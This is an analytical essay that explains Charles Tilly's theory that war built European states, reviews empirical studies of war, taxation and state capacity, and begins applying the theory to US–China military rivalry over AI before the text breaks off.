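# Tilly's theory of war and state formation, applied to military competition over AI

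## How Tilly thought war built states

Charles Tilly (1929–2008) was an American sociologist and historian who argued that European rulers built modern states largely as a by-product of preparing for war. To pay for armies, rulers had to tax their subjects, break the power of rivals at home and hire officials to do both, and many of the offices they set up outlasted the wars. Scholars call this the bellicist theory of the state.

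Governments now compete over military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), and Tilly's theory offers one way to work out how that rivalry might change the governments themselves. Tilly studied the growth of what is now called state capacity, a state's ability to carry out its decisions, which includes raising revenue, enforcing rules, gathering information and delivering services. If preparing for war once increased state capacity, preparing to use AI in war might increase it again. But that depends on a series of steps, any of which can fail.

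Tilly laid out the steps in a short, speculative essay, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). It grew out of his historical work on Western Europe, above all on France after 1600, but he warned that it carried "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name." His later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States, AD 990–1990* (1990), explained why the same pressure produced such different states.

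### Kings, lords and racketeers

Tilly defines a national state as a relatively centralized organization whose officials claim, with more or less success, control over the main concentrated means of violence in a large, continuous territory. In 1500 few European kings could credibly make that claim. Lords kept private armies, cities backed pirates, nobles protected bandits, and royal troops often lived by robbing the villages they passed through. A king needed some of his lords to bring their men to fight a war, but those lords were also the most likely to join a rebellion or a foreign enemy. Tilly observes that before the seventeenth century, civil war reliably followed when a child took the throne.

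Tilly compared governments to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. Many governments have worked in much the same way, because they provoked or invented foreign threats, or because their own soldiers and tax collectors were the largest danger their subjects faced. Tilly took the economics from Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice who treated government as a business that sells protection whether people want it or not. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds a year, and collects 75 million in taxes to do it. Lane called the remaining 25 million tribute, a monopoly profit on force. If one of the prince's merchants pays 10 pounds toward the cost, while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 for the same access to markets, that merchant has a 5-pound advantage. Some subjects could therefore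 profit from their ruler's wars too, and alliances between kings and wealthy subjects recur throughout Tilly's account.

He then separated four things that rulers do with organized violence, each of which tended to leave its own kind of organization behind.

| Activity | What the ruler does | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| War making | Eliminates or neutralizes rivals outside the territory | Armies, navies and the services that supply them |
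| State making | Eliminates or neutralizes rivals inside the territory | Lasting instruments of surveillance and control |
| Protection | Eliminates or neutralizes the enemies of the ruler's supporters | Courts and representative assemblies, where supporters could demand the protection due to them |
| Extraction | Acquires the means for the other three, by anything from plunder to regular taxation | Fiscal offices and accounting systems |

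In this scheme, "state making" covers disarming barons and razing their castles, but leaves out most of what people would ordinarily call building a state. The activities also overlap. For example, a war against the commercial rivals of a country's merchants also counts as protecting those merchants.

### From war to tax offices: the case of France

Tilly's idealized sequence begins with a great lord who fights well enough to dominate a large territory and must then pay for the next war. France is an example of the steps that followed.

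In September 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent to continue his war against the emperor Charles V. The loan started a series of bonds secured on the city's revenues. By 1595 the national debt was 300 million francs. When Louis XIV died in 1715, it had reached about 3 billion, roughly eighteen years of royal revenue.

Borrowing on this scale pushed the crown toward extraction. In Tilly's account, a ruler short of money could raise some in the short run by conquest, by selling property or by dispossessing a few rich men. In the long run, the ruler needed steady access to people who could arrange credit, and regular taxes to pay them back. In France, the great capitalists both lent to the king and held the contracts to collect his taxes.

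To tax a province, rulers had to subdue or win over the people who already controlled it, and in this way extraction turned into state making. In the 1620s Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister to Louis XIII, began systematically demolishing the castles of rebel lords, both Protestant and Catholic, and the king condemned dueling and private armies. The crown also sent out intendants, commissioners whom it appointed and could recall, to supervise the provinces and speed up tax collection. Rulers also bought off magnates with tax exemptions, honorific offices and claims on the treasury, until the magnates' own welfare depended on preserving the existing structure of power.

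Collecting resources for war created lasting organizations, such as tax agencies, police forces, courts, treasuries and keepers of accounts. Building armies created others, including war industries, supply bureaucracies and, rather later, schools. All of these helped rulers hold down the next rival and pay for the next war, so the process reinforced itself. It was still slow. Richelieu was proclaiming a royal monopoly of force by the late 1620s, yet great nobles raised armies against the crown again in the Fronde, the civil wars of 1648 to 1653, and Parisian investors whom the government had failed to pay took their side. Only the regency after 1715 passed without an armed uprising.

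According to Tilly, the people who waged war, raised taxes and sought credit did not intend to create national states and did not ordinarily foresee them. They wanted to check their competitors and enjoy power in a secure territory. Francis I, for example, wanted Milan. A ruler's aims are therefore a poorer guide to the kind of government that will emerge than what the ruler had to do, and with whom, to pay for armed force.

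Before the twentieth century, a state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear, and each large war generally ended with fewer national states than had entered it. In *A Millennium of European State Formation*, a review of Tilly's book, Stuurman (1995) reports that Europe had more than 1,000 independent political units around the year 900 to 1000 and about 30 in the twentieth century. He describes the logic of this competition as Darwinian, and he praises Tilly for not reading the nations of the nineteenth century back into the Middle Ages.

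In Tilly's theory, a new weapon matters mainly because of its price and the people a ruler has to coerce or win over to pay for it. The economic historian Richard Bean had argued that better cannon in the fifteenth century made small forts worthless and so gave the advantage to large, centralized states. Tilly thought the dates were wrong, because artillery sieges of fortified cities, backed by infantry, became the practice only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. A new style of fortification, the *trace italienne*, also soon made the guns less effective. But he accepted Bean's point that different ways of organizing force cost very different amounts. After 1400, rulers sought larger, more permanent and more expensive forces, and their budgets, taxes and staffs grew rapidly.

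### Why Prussia needed more officials than Holland

How much state does a war leave behind? Tilly offered two rules, both with the proviso that other things are equal.

The first is that more expensive activities leave a larger organizational residue, meaning lasting offices and staff. A government that kept a big standing army tended to get a bulky bureaucracy to service it. The size of the residue depended little on whether the activity succeeded. Portugal failed to keep its merchants' competitors in the spice trade out of the Mediterranean, but still ended up with a massive organization.

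The second rule is that a government can raise the resources it needs with a smaller apparatus where the economy is rich and commercialized, but needs a larger one where people are few and trade is thin. Tilly's classic case of scarcity is Brandenburg-Prussia, which tried to build an army to match those of much bigger neighbors and in the process militarized and bureaucratized a good deal of German social life. Holland, by contrast, collected high taxes with a surprisingly small fiscal apparatus. By his account, England also managed with relatively few officials.

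Trade is easier to tax than land because goods pass through ports, straits and city gates, where a few officers can stop them. Denmark, at the entrance to the Baltic, could charge customs on a large share of northern commerce. To tax land, officials have to find out who holds which fields and what they yield, then collect from thousands of scattered households, some of them controlled by a landlord who would rather keep the money. Tilly applied similar reasoning to state making. Subduing a country of great landlords or distinct religious groups took more resources than subduing one like Sweden, where power was fragmented and the culture homogeneous, and Sweden's apparatus of control stayed small and effective.

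Tilly's rules distinguish between the money a government raises and the number of people it employs to raise it, while the phrase "a strong state" blurs the two. A large tax office may be a sign that taxes are hard to collect. The rules can also conflict, since a rich country that spends heavily on war has both high costs and ample resources, and Tilly gave no weights for deciding which matters more.

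The second rule is less certain than the first. Stuurman cites the political scientist Thomas Ertman, who argued in 1994 that highly developed market economies have larger and more sophisticated tax-gathering organizations. If Ertman is right, the rule has the relationship backwards, and England is a bad example of it. This dispute does not affect the first rule.

### Three paths to the same kind of state

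In the 1990 book, Tilly developed the contrast between poor and rich territories into a general explanation of why European states differed. He focused on coercion, the use of violence and administration to control people in a territory, and capital, which for him included markets, transport and credit. Every state combined the two to some degree, but the mix varied with the ruler's surroundings.

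On the coercion-intensive path, usually that of a princedom or monarchy with few cities, rulers drew on a countryside where little money changed hands. Peasants got almost nothing from the state and gave up part of their harvest only under duress. Local lords collected it and passed a share to the ruler. On the capital-intensive path, typical of city-states such as Venice and Genoa, money was plentiful and merchants were strong enough to refuse a prince or set conditions for him. Where the state's priority was protecting trade, as in Venice and Holland, oligarchies of the people it protected tended to run politics. The third path, which Tilly called capitalized coercion, combined the two. A territorial ruler took in cities and their capital and put them to productive use rather than merely extracting money from them. Such states formed mostly at the edges of Europe's belt of trading cities,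 where capital was, in Tilly's words, "accessible but not overwhelming." According to Stuurman, Britain, France and Prussia gained the most from this path in the long run.

Capitalized coercion won because it supplied authority, credit and population together. City-states had authority and credit but too few people, while purely coercive monarchies had people and authority but too little capital. The shortage of people became fatal once states conscripted their own populations. Tilly told the historians Vries and van den Hoven, in an interview about the book (*As a matter of fact there are very few nation-states*), that the number of men between about 18 and 25 made a real difference to whether a nineteenth-century state could survive. States that relied mainly on capital or mainly on coercion disappeared, except for places like Andorra and Liechtenstein, which gave up any claim to international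 power and made arrangements with their neighbors.

When asked whether this outcome was inevitable as things stood in 1750, Tilly answered "No, not at all," and imagined a Europe that went back to mercenary armies. Stuurman accepts that the demands of war and the mix of capital and coercion are necessary to explain the differences among states, but denies that they are sufficient.

### Why taxes stayed up after the wars

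Tilly uses the ratchet effect to explain how states accumulated capacity from one war to the next. The effect is the tendency of taxes and spending raised in war not to fall back to their former level in peacetime. A state that shrank to its old size after every war would never have accumulated much capacity.

Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live off their own estates and to levy taxes only for war. Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell broke with this in the subsidy bills of 1534 and 1540, which allowed extraordinary taxes for other reasons. But war remained the main reason taxes rose. Tilly reports that the fight against Napoleon pushed Britain's tax burden up from 15 percent of national income to 24 percent, nearly triple the French rate.

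Those figures show the wartime rise. The ratchet claim also depends on how much of that rise lasted after the war, and Tilly gives no number for that. Parliament did lift some of the wartime burden when it abolished the income tax in 1816, the year after Waterloo.

The idea came from two economists, Peacock and Wiseman (1961), who compiled British government spending from 1890 to 1955 in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* and called the pattern a displacement effect. In wartime a government raises tax rates and adds new taxes. When the fighting stops, it keeps the taxes and spends the extra revenue on unmet social wants. According to Perlego's *Public Expenditure*, which draws on the economist Richard Musgrave, the effect seems to have operated only briefly in Britain and West Germany after the two world wars, and less strongly in the United States. This evidence is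 weaker than Tilly's image of a new floor under peacetime budgets would suggest, and it comes from wars that mobilized whole populations.

### Ruling without the lords

For most of this history, kings who had disarmed their great lords still governed through them. No monarch could pay for a professional staff that reached down to ordinary subjects, so every European government before the French Revolution relied on local notables such as the Junkers (the landed nobles of Prussia), English justices of the peace, and lords of various kinds. These notables worked with the crown but were not its officials in any strong sense. They had wide discretion in their own areas and remained potential rivals to the king.

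Direct rule is the government of individuals by the state's own officials, without local power holders in between. Tilly describes two expensive measures that brought it about, extending officialdom into the local community and creating police forces that answered to the government. These forces were separate from the army and not subordinate to individual patrons, which made them much less useful to disaffected magnates. Stuurman dates the change to between 1750 and 1850, when salaried bureaucrats replaced aristocrats and prelates, and national administrations began to intervene in villages, households and firms. Direct rule also spread through conquest. Tilly, for example, traced much of the Dutch state's centralized structure, already visible by the 1820s, to the French occupation.

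Direct rule let governments ask far more of people, including sons for the army, and people asked for things in return. Tilly told Vries and van den Hoven that officials who had to conscript a national army repeatedly made deals, a process he called "the creation of citizenship." Peasants, workers and capitalists all acquired claims on the state and used them to turn it toward roads, schools and welfare. States began to take 10 or 15 percent of national product or more, a level Britain had reached early. As the state grew, the military's share of the budget fell, and by the end of the nineteenth century social services, broadly defined, were absorbing more of the budget than the armed forces.

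Resistance mattered earlier too. When ordinary people fought back hard against taxes and recruitment, rulers conceded rights, assemblies and courts of appeal, which limited what later rulers could do. Popular action achieved most when part of the elite joined it, as the English gentry did against Charles I. Stuurman doubts this step in Tilly's argument most. He objects that representative assemblies date from the Middle Ages, before the costly wars that supposedly produced them. He adds that military effort weakened assemblies in seventeenth-century France and Prussia, and that where they survived, they did so despite it.

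Direct rule increased what the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, called infrastructural power, the capacity of the state to penetrate civil society and carry out its decisions throughout the realm. He contrasted it with despotic power, the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. His example of a ruler with great despotic power is an imaginary Red Queen, who can have anyone at hand beheaded, though people out of her sight are fairly safe. A modern democracy cannot behead its opponents, but it can assess and tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and it can call up stored information on everyone and enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day.

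State capacity means nearly the same thing as infrastructural power. Neither measures how harsh a government is. Mann suggested that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, and that neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

Two of Mann's qualifications matter for any attempt to extend Tilly's argument. First, the techniques behind infrastructural power, such as literacy, coinage and fast communications, develop across society and do not belong to the state, so improving them need not shift the balance of power between a government and everyone else. Second, Mann judges that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weaker groups but feeble against dominant ones. Such a government can deduct income tax from every worker's pay and still have to negotiate with the owners of the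 country's largest firms.

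## When war has and has not built states

Tilly published his theory with little systematic evidence, and other scholars have since tested it with data on borders, battles and taxes. Their results disagree, partly because some scholars test whether war made states larger and others test whether it made them better at collecting taxes. Tax collection is a much closer measure of state capacity than size is, but the dispute about size also matters because Tilly believed war removed the states that failed to keep up.

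### Did war make states larger?

If costly weapons drove small states out of Europe, the typical state should have grown as cannon, fortresses and standing armies became more expensive. Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, tested this by mapping every European state between 1100 and 1790. He counted a territory as a state if it was free of foreign occupation, could levy taxes and had its own executive. Many cities and small principalities of the Holy Roman Empire qualify under these rules.

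The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometers in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometers in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790 because a few enormous states pulled the average up. Large states were also more likely to disappear. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was roughly a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. This pattern held before, during and after the military revolution, the changes in weapons, fortification and training that made European war far more expensive, mostly between 1450 and 1700.

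Abramson argues that small states survived because they could buy military force. Before mass conscription, a rich city could hire an Italian or German commander and his men for a season, and in the fifteenth century Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France. He argues that trade determined where small states lasted. Towns with money could resist princes, so a belt of territory from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy stayed fragmented while large states formed around it. Since political fragmentation might also have helped towns grow, Abramson looked at variations in temperature that made some areas better for growing cereals and so able to feed larger populations. He found more small states where the climate favored towns.

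In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) matched Abramson's borders to 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790 and came to a different conclusion. They objected that the size of the typical state gives a tiny statelet the same weight as France. They instead measured the probability that two randomly chosen points in Europe belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, even though the number of states fell only from 263 to 215. Both findings can be true because most states stayed small while a few large ones came to hold much more of the land.

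Cederman and colleagues linked territorial gains to particular wars, which Abramson had not done with his border data. They counted a gain as war-related if one state took land from another during or just after a war in which the two fought on opposite sides. By this measure, Prussia and Russia grew mainly through war, while France gained somewhat more land peacefully than through war. The researchers then compared every pair of European states in five-year steps, which gave more than three million observations. Larger states took land from smaller ones mostly in wartime, and states that had already conquered a lot tended to conquer more.

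They also found a likely reason why Abramson's large states seemed so fragile. Many states ended for reasons unrelated to war, such as dynastic unions. Large states disappeared more often than small ones in peacetime, but less often in wartime.

Some of the evidence is weaker. When Cederman and colleagues compared each country only with its own past, they could no longer distinguish the effect of earlier conquests from zero, although they still found an effect when they ran the same kind of test on pairs of states. They also concede that they cannot fully separate cause from effect, since wars enlarge states and large states start more wars. Still, the results support a moderate version of Tilly's claim, in which war enlarged the great powers without eliminating most of the small states.

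Even this version of the theory fits the evidence only until the First World War. The measure of concentration stayed above 0.3 through the nineteenth century, fell after the war, and reached 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Cederman and colleagues point to nationalism and international norms against conquest as explanations. A badly prepared state is much less likely to disappear today than in 1700, so for Tilly's theory to hold now, war would have to build states mainly through what rulers do at home.

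### Marriage, alliances and the Church

Other critics accept that states grew but doubt that war was the main reason. Gorski and Sharma argue that royal families built large states by inheritance. Once estates passed whole to the eldest son, and ruling houses married into one another, territories merged without conquest. They count twelve dynasties in 1300 and five in 1610.

Cederman and colleagues reply that many of these marriages were themselves terms of peace treaties. Their best example is the Habsburgs, the family most famous for expanding by marriage. Marriage accounts for much of their early growth, but they won their huge gains in the southeast by fighting the Ottomans, with whom they never intermarried. Peaceful unions also usually guaranteed the new province some autonomy, which limited what its ruler could take from it. This seems to me the stronger reply on state capacity, because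 a king who inherits a province with its privileges intact gains territory but not much more revenue.

Spruyt objects to the Darwinian picture, in which war is necessary and sufficient to produce a state. Many states survived through alliances and bargaining without building great armies. Cederman and colleagues largely agree on this point, listing alliances and rough terrain among the forces that kept conquest from snowballing into a single empire over Europe. Alliances matter for Tilly's chain because a ruler with a dependable ally can avoid some of the taxes and officials that self-defense would require.

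Grzymala-Busse looks further back, to medieval institutions and above all the Catholic Church, and argues that war sometimes interrupted the growth of states. Cederman and colleagues answer that war was central to territorial growth after 1490, but they acknowledge that their evidence does not cover how the states were founded. Her objection therefore stands on the origins of states, while Tilly's theory is better supported as an account of how existing states grew.

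### Why frequent war is not enough

Medieval Europeans and the rulers of precolonial Bali fought constantly without building strong states. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, argue that whether war built states depended on how much money mattered for winning. Their mathematical model has two rulers who each decide how far to centralize taxes, knowing that war may come.

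Each country in the model consists of many districts. At first each district has its own lord, who taxes it and keeps the proceeds. Trade between districts is low because a merchant who crosses a boundary pays two lords. A ruler who takes over a district removes the overlapping taxes, which increases trade, and collects the revenue that used to go to the lord. The lord resists, so the ruler has to fight him or buy him off. Rulers start with the weakest lords, so each further district costs more than the last. Raising revenue R therefore costs c × R², where c is higher in countries with powerful regional lords or deep ethnic or religious divisions.

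The rulers then live through two periods. If there is peace, each keeps his revenue in both. If there is war, both spend everything they collect in the first period on fighting. In the second period the winner takes the revenue of both countries and the loser gets nothing. The probability that ruler H (home) defeats ruler F (foreign) is

$$p = \frac{L_H^{\alpha} R_H^{\lambda}}{L_H^{\alpha} R_H^{\lambda} + L_F^{\alpha} R_F^{\lambda}}$$

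L is the size of each army, α measures how much manpower matters, and λ (lambda) measures how much money matters. If the armies are the same size, L cancels out and the odds depend only on revenue and λ. At λ = 0, money makes no difference and each side has an even chance of winning. A ruler with twice his rival's revenue wins 59 percent of the time at λ = 0.5, 67 percent at λ = 1 and 89 percent at λ = 3.

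Suppose two identical rulers each face c = 0.01. Without war, one more unit of revenue is worth 2, because the ruler collects it in both periods. Raising that unit costs 0.02 × R, which reaches 2 when R is 100, so each ruler builds a tax system that yields 100.

The next case adds a 40 percent chance of war, in which money has little effect on who wins (λ = 0.5). If war comes, the ruler spends the first-period unit on fighting. The second-period unit is worth only 0.5, because the rival has an even chance of taking it. The extra money also slightly improves the ruler's odds, which is worth another 0.25. An extra unit of revenue is therefore worth 0.75 in war and 2 in peace, or 1.5 on average (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.75). The ruler now stops at 75, so the threat of war has cut state building by a quarter.

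The same calculation for other values of λ gives the following results.

| How much money matters (λ) | Value of an extra unit of revenue in war | Average value with a 40% chance of war | Revenue each ruler builds up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 80 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.4 | 120 |

The general formula for two identical rulers is R = (1/c) × [1 + (θ/4) × (λ − 3)], where θ is the probability of war. A higher probability of war reduces state building when λ is below 3 and increases it when λ is above 3. Gennaioli and Voth prove that the formula holds for λ up to 1. For larger λ, a stable solution is not guaranteed, although one exists for the numbers in the table.

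To study higher values and unequal countries, they used a simpler version in which the chance of winning rises linearly with the difference in revenue. Both rulers build less than they would in peace when money matters little, and more when it matters a great deal. In between, the ruler of the cohesive country builds more and the ruler of the divided country builds less, because he expects to lose whatever he builds. For example, if c is 1 in the cohesive country and 1.4 in the divided one, the chance of war is 40 percent, and λ = 0.9 (the scale differs from the one in the table), the cohesive ruler raises about 9 percent more revenue than in peacetime and the divided ruler about 6 percent less.

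In the model, who attacks also depends on how much money affects the outcome of a war. If money hardly matters, the poorer ruler has the most to gain from war, since he has a decent chance of capturing a richer neighbor's revenue. If money is decisive, the richer ruler attacks, and war moves territory toward the states that are already best at taxing it.

Gennaioli and Voth think the military revolution raised λ, the degree to which money decides wars, in Europe. The new fortresses were very expensive, and they prolonged wars because winning a battle no longer gave control of a territory. Governments also had to drill and pay soldiers all year. By the eighteenth century, even one of the English navy's smaller ships cost more than the capital of the largest industrial companies. Ming China and the Ottoman Empire, by contrast, faced nomads, against whom gunpowder was much less effective, and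 neither developed a centralized tax system. The Ottomans kept the existing taxes in each place they conquered.

The lords in the model are too small to act together, and their resistance stays the same however dangerous the neighbors are. In practice, a foreign threat might rally them behind the king, or they might prefer the invader.

### The evidence from battles and taxes

Gennaioli and Voth compared the revenues of the two sides in 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800 to test whether money became more important in war. Before 1650, the richer power won less than half the time, and a larger financial advantage did not help. After 1650, the richer power won more often, and its chances improved as the revenue gap widened. At the largest gaps, it was up to three times as likely to win as its opponent. Differences in population had no consistent effect.

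The statistical evidence for a turning point is weaker than this contrast suggests. The regressions use at most 257 of the battles, only 38 of them from before 1650. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 in the early period and 0.62 in the later one, a difference well within the margin of error. The later estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The evidence that money helped across the whole period is a little stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in the revenue advantage raised the richer side's chance of victory from about 55 to 63 percent.

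Taxation diverged widely between states. Gennaioli and Voth measure tax pressure as revenue per person divided by an urban worker's daily wage, so that a country does not score highly just for being rich. Between 1500 and the 1780s, tax pressure rose from 1.5 days' wages to 15.5 in England but fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in the Ottoman Empire. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 and about 5 percent of it in 1780, and its neighbors eventually divided Poland among themselves.

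In the model, this divergence comes from internal fragmentation. Gennaioli and Voth scored 17 states on area, ethnic or linguistic divisions, and the number of separate states on their territory in 1300. Before 1650, tax pressure never fell from one half-century to the next in the more cohesive states, and it fell in one case out of eight in the more fragmented ones. After 1650, it fell in one case out of eight in the cohesive states and one out of three in the fragmented ones. Some rulers apparently gave up, as the model predicts. If war always built states, tax pressure should have fallen less often as war grew more expensive.

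Gennaioli and Voth also looked at periods when a state's neighbors were fighting more than usual. Before 1650, revenue in such periods grew more slowly than average in both cohesive and fragmented states. After 1650, it grew slightly faster than average in the cohesive states but still lagged in the fragmented ones. This is the most direct evidence for the model's claim that the threat of war can hold back state building. However, the samples are small (53 observations in the main tax regressions), and they present the results only as correlations that fit their theory.

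### Latin America and Africa

Latin America is the usual counterexample to Tilly. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), the sociologist Miguel Centeno argued that the region's international wars were too few and too limited to build strong states. No defeated state disappeared, and governments never had to tax their own elites directly because they paid for the wars with foreign loans and customs duties.

Schenoni (2021) argues in *Bringing War Back in* that this description fits the twentieth century but not the nineteenth. Between 1820 and 1914, Latin American states fought 8 international wars and European states fought 11. The Latin American wars lasted 25 months on average, compared with 6 in Europe, and killed a larger share of the population. The Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870, in which Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay fought Paraguay, caused about 310,000 battle deaths, more than the Crimean War.

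Schenoni thinks scholars missed the effect because they analyzed winners and losers together. In his account, war gives officials and politicians in the capital a chance to raise taxes and strengthen the army over the objections of provincial landowners, warlords and the church. These opponents are discredited if the country wins, but if it loses, they come to power and undo these changes.

To test this, he followed 18 countries from 1865 to 1913 and compared changes in the defeated states with changes in the others. He used miles of railroad to measure the state's reach across its territory, and revenue per person to measure extraction. In his simplest analysis, defeat left a country with 1,719 fewer miles of track than it would otherwise have had. The regional average in 1900 was about 2,000. Defeat also reduced revenue per person by about 41 percent. (Schenoni's text gives 70 percent,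 but that is how much more the undefeated states collected.) After he controlled for factors such as exports, urbanization and the size of the army, the losses fell to 391 miles and about 17 percent. His most cautious estimates are 12 miles and 2 percent. The estimates consistently show losses, but their size depends heavily on the method.

Paraguay is his clearest case. Before the war, its government owned 90 percent of the land, ran a foundry and a shipyard, and fielded around 40,000 men. After the defeat, the victors disbanded the army and destroyed the river defenses. A force of 2,500 soldiers then took up a fifth of the national budget, and rival factions sold off the public land under laws of 1883 and 1885. In Argentina, the army that emerged from the same war later occupied Patagonia and defeated the province of Buenos Aires, and the government then abolished the provincial militias.

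The war killed or displaced a huge part of Paraguay's population, so it is hard to tell how much of the country's collapse came from the politics of defeat and how much from the destruction itself. Schenoni's comparison also assumes that chance largely decided who won. If stronger states tended to win, some of the losers' apparent weakness after defeat existed before the war. He offers evidence that winners and losers were on similar paths beforehand, but the comparison covers only six wars.

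His findings nevertheless count against Tilly's view that the organization a war leaves behind depends little on whether the state succeeds in it, since Paraguay lost most of that organization within a few years.

Schenoni also defends customs duties as a sign of state capacity, because a government has to suppress smuggling to collect them and because local consumers pay them in the end. By 1900, Chile and Uruguay may have raised more revenue per person than any European country. This answers Centeno only in part, because trade is easier to tax than land, so high customs revenue is weak evidence that a government can assess incomes or land in the interior.

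The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst made an argument about Africa similar to Centeno's. African governments after independence rarely had to fear conquest, because other states and international organizations upheld the colonial borders. Governments could therefore survive without controlling or taxing much of the countryside, where sparse populations made both expensive. Herbst's explanation supports the bellicist theory, since it attributes weak states to the absence of the pressure Tilly described. But research by Dincecco, Fenske and Onorato, which Cederman and colleagues cite, found that warfare in Africa did produce states with high fiscal capacity, and that these states also had high levels of internal conflict.

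### Loans, rents and direct taxation

Centeno's point about foreign loans has become a separate line of research. *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run* (Queralt 2019) compares wars funded by taxes with wars funded by money from abroad. To tax for a war, a government has to learn who owns what and check that people pay, and it keeps that ability afterwards. Taxpayers may also demand a share of power in return, and having a say in how the government spends the money makes them more willing to pay. Queralt argues that this is how the effect of a war lasts for generations.

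A foreign loan can postpone this process. If the government repays the loan out of taxes, the war still builds fiscal capacity, only later. But if the government defaults and the lenders cancel the debt or accept something other than tax revenue in settlement, the government has fought the war without building a tax system to pay for it. Francis I, by contrast, had borrowed from his own subjects.

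Lenders could also take over part of the state's work. The Ottoman Empire took its first foreign loan in 1854 to fight the Crimean War and defaulted in the 1870s. In 1881 it handed several revenues, including those from salt and tobacco, to an administration that was good at collecting money but answered to the empire's bondholders.

According to Goenaga, Sabaté and Teorell (2018), scholars agree that the mass wars of the twentieth century expanded taxation but dispute how far nineteenth-century wars increased fiscal capacity. Queralt's distinction may explain part of the dispute, since a study that groups all wars together will mix those that forced governments to tax with those that did not.

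The same question arises for rebel movements, which start with no state. Jüde (2022), in *Making or un-making states*, distinguishes three ways an armed movement can support itself. It can live on rents, which are income such as mineral wealth or foreign aid that doesn't require broad taxation, leave collection to intermediaries such as traditional chiefs, or collect resources from people directly. Jüde argues that only direct collection forces a movement to develop lasting, state-like institutions. Many modern armed groups can avoid this work by choosing an easier source of income, which Tilly's kings could rarely do if they wanted to fight.

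Jüde examined three very successful insurgencies: the Eritrean People's Liberation Front, the Somali National Movement in Somaliland and the South West Africa People's Organization in Namibia. He calls the study a plausibility probe, a first check on whether an argument deserves a fuller test. He concludes that war can still make states in the Global South, but only under rare conditions.

### Four conditions

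The evidence suggests that war, or the threat of it, builds state capacity when all of the following hold:

- Money decides wars. If a poorer state has nearly the same chance of winning, extra revenue mostly makes a ruler a more attractive target.
- The money comes from the state's own population. Rents, and foreign loans that the government never repays from taxes, let it fight without learning to tax.
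- Defeat is costly. Rulers who expect to keep their territory and income whatever happens have little reason to take on powerful subjects. But a defeat can also destroy the capacity that the war effort created.
- Rulers can overcome internal opposition. In a divided country, the same foreign threat may lead the government to stop competing.

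## What the theory predicts about rivalry over AI

The United States and China compete over military AI without being at war. Tilly wrote about "war and preparation for war," so their rivalry can still put pressure on each government. But the pressure has to be strong enough to make officials raise money and confront powerful people at home, which is harder in peacetime.

### Rivalry without a war

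Some scholars think rivalry matters more than fighting. Thies (2005), in *War, Rivalry, and State Building in Latin America*, proposed replacing war with rivalry in the bellicist theory. Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar (2016), in *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation*, report that Thies found no significant effect of wars between states on taxation in twentieth-century South America, while long, threatening rivalries increased it. He found similar results in Central America and sub-Saharan Africa. However, *Rebels, Rivals, and Post-colonial State-building*, which covers 72 developing countries from 1972 to 2002, reports that governments that responded to rival states collected less tax.

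Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar argue that the effect depends on a country's allies and political system. A government can leave part of its defense to a strong ally. Voters in a democracy may then demand lower taxes, while an autocrat may use the protection to take more from the population.

To test this, they compared taxes per person between 1820 and 2006 with the military capability of each country's rivals and allies. Their index of capability combines population, heavy industry, energy use, troops and military spending. Two states counted as rivals only if they had at least three militarized disputes, so a purely technological race would not count as a rivalry.

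Before 1939, the strength of a country's rivals had little effect on its taxes. After 1945, countries without allies taxed more when their rivals were strong, but this effect was smaller for countries with stronger allies. In the main estimates, it reached zero when a country's allies held about 31 percent of world capability. For example, having rivals with a tenth of world capability was associated with about $220 more tax per person (in 1990 dollars) in a country without allies, and about $130 less in one whose allies held half. Among countries with strong allies, autocracies taxed more when they faced strong rivals, while democracies taxed less.

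Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar call these results "preliminary and uncertain" because the margins of error vary greatly with the method. When they accounted for the similarity of observations from the same country, the tax increase in countries without allies became hard to distinguish from zero. They describe that increase inconsistently, once as matching the bellicist story and once as close to zero. The dampening effect of allies held up better, though it also weakened when they measured taxes as a share of the economy. If the pattern extends to AI, the democracies that the United States protects should raise taxes least in response to the rivalry.

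The Cold War is the closest precedent, since the superpowers armed against each other for decades without a direct war. Desch (1996), in *War and strong states, peace and weak states?*, concludes that the two world wars and the Cold War strengthened states, but he does not separate the Cold War's effect from that of the world wars. Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, argues that Americans' suspicion of state power kept their country from becoming a garrison state, one organized around military preparation. Domin (2002), reviewing the book, also attributes this outcome to the comparative absence of a military threat and to favorable geography. If Friedberg is right, AI rivalry has to overcome unusually strong resistance to state growth in the United States, the country that leads in AI.

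Even actual wars often failed to raise revenue for long. In *The state does not live by warfare alone*, Goenaga, Sabaté and Teorell (2022) studied 27 American and European countries from 1816 to 1913. They found that only very intense wars had a lasting effect, and that such wars were extremely rare.

### Nuclear weapons and secure borders

A ruler in 1700 who was unprepared for war could lose his state. A nuclear-armed government that falls behind in AI can still deter an invader with a better army by threatening to destroy it, so its survival depends less on matching every military advance. It therefore has less reason to fight its taxpayers or its largest companies over the resources it needs to compete.

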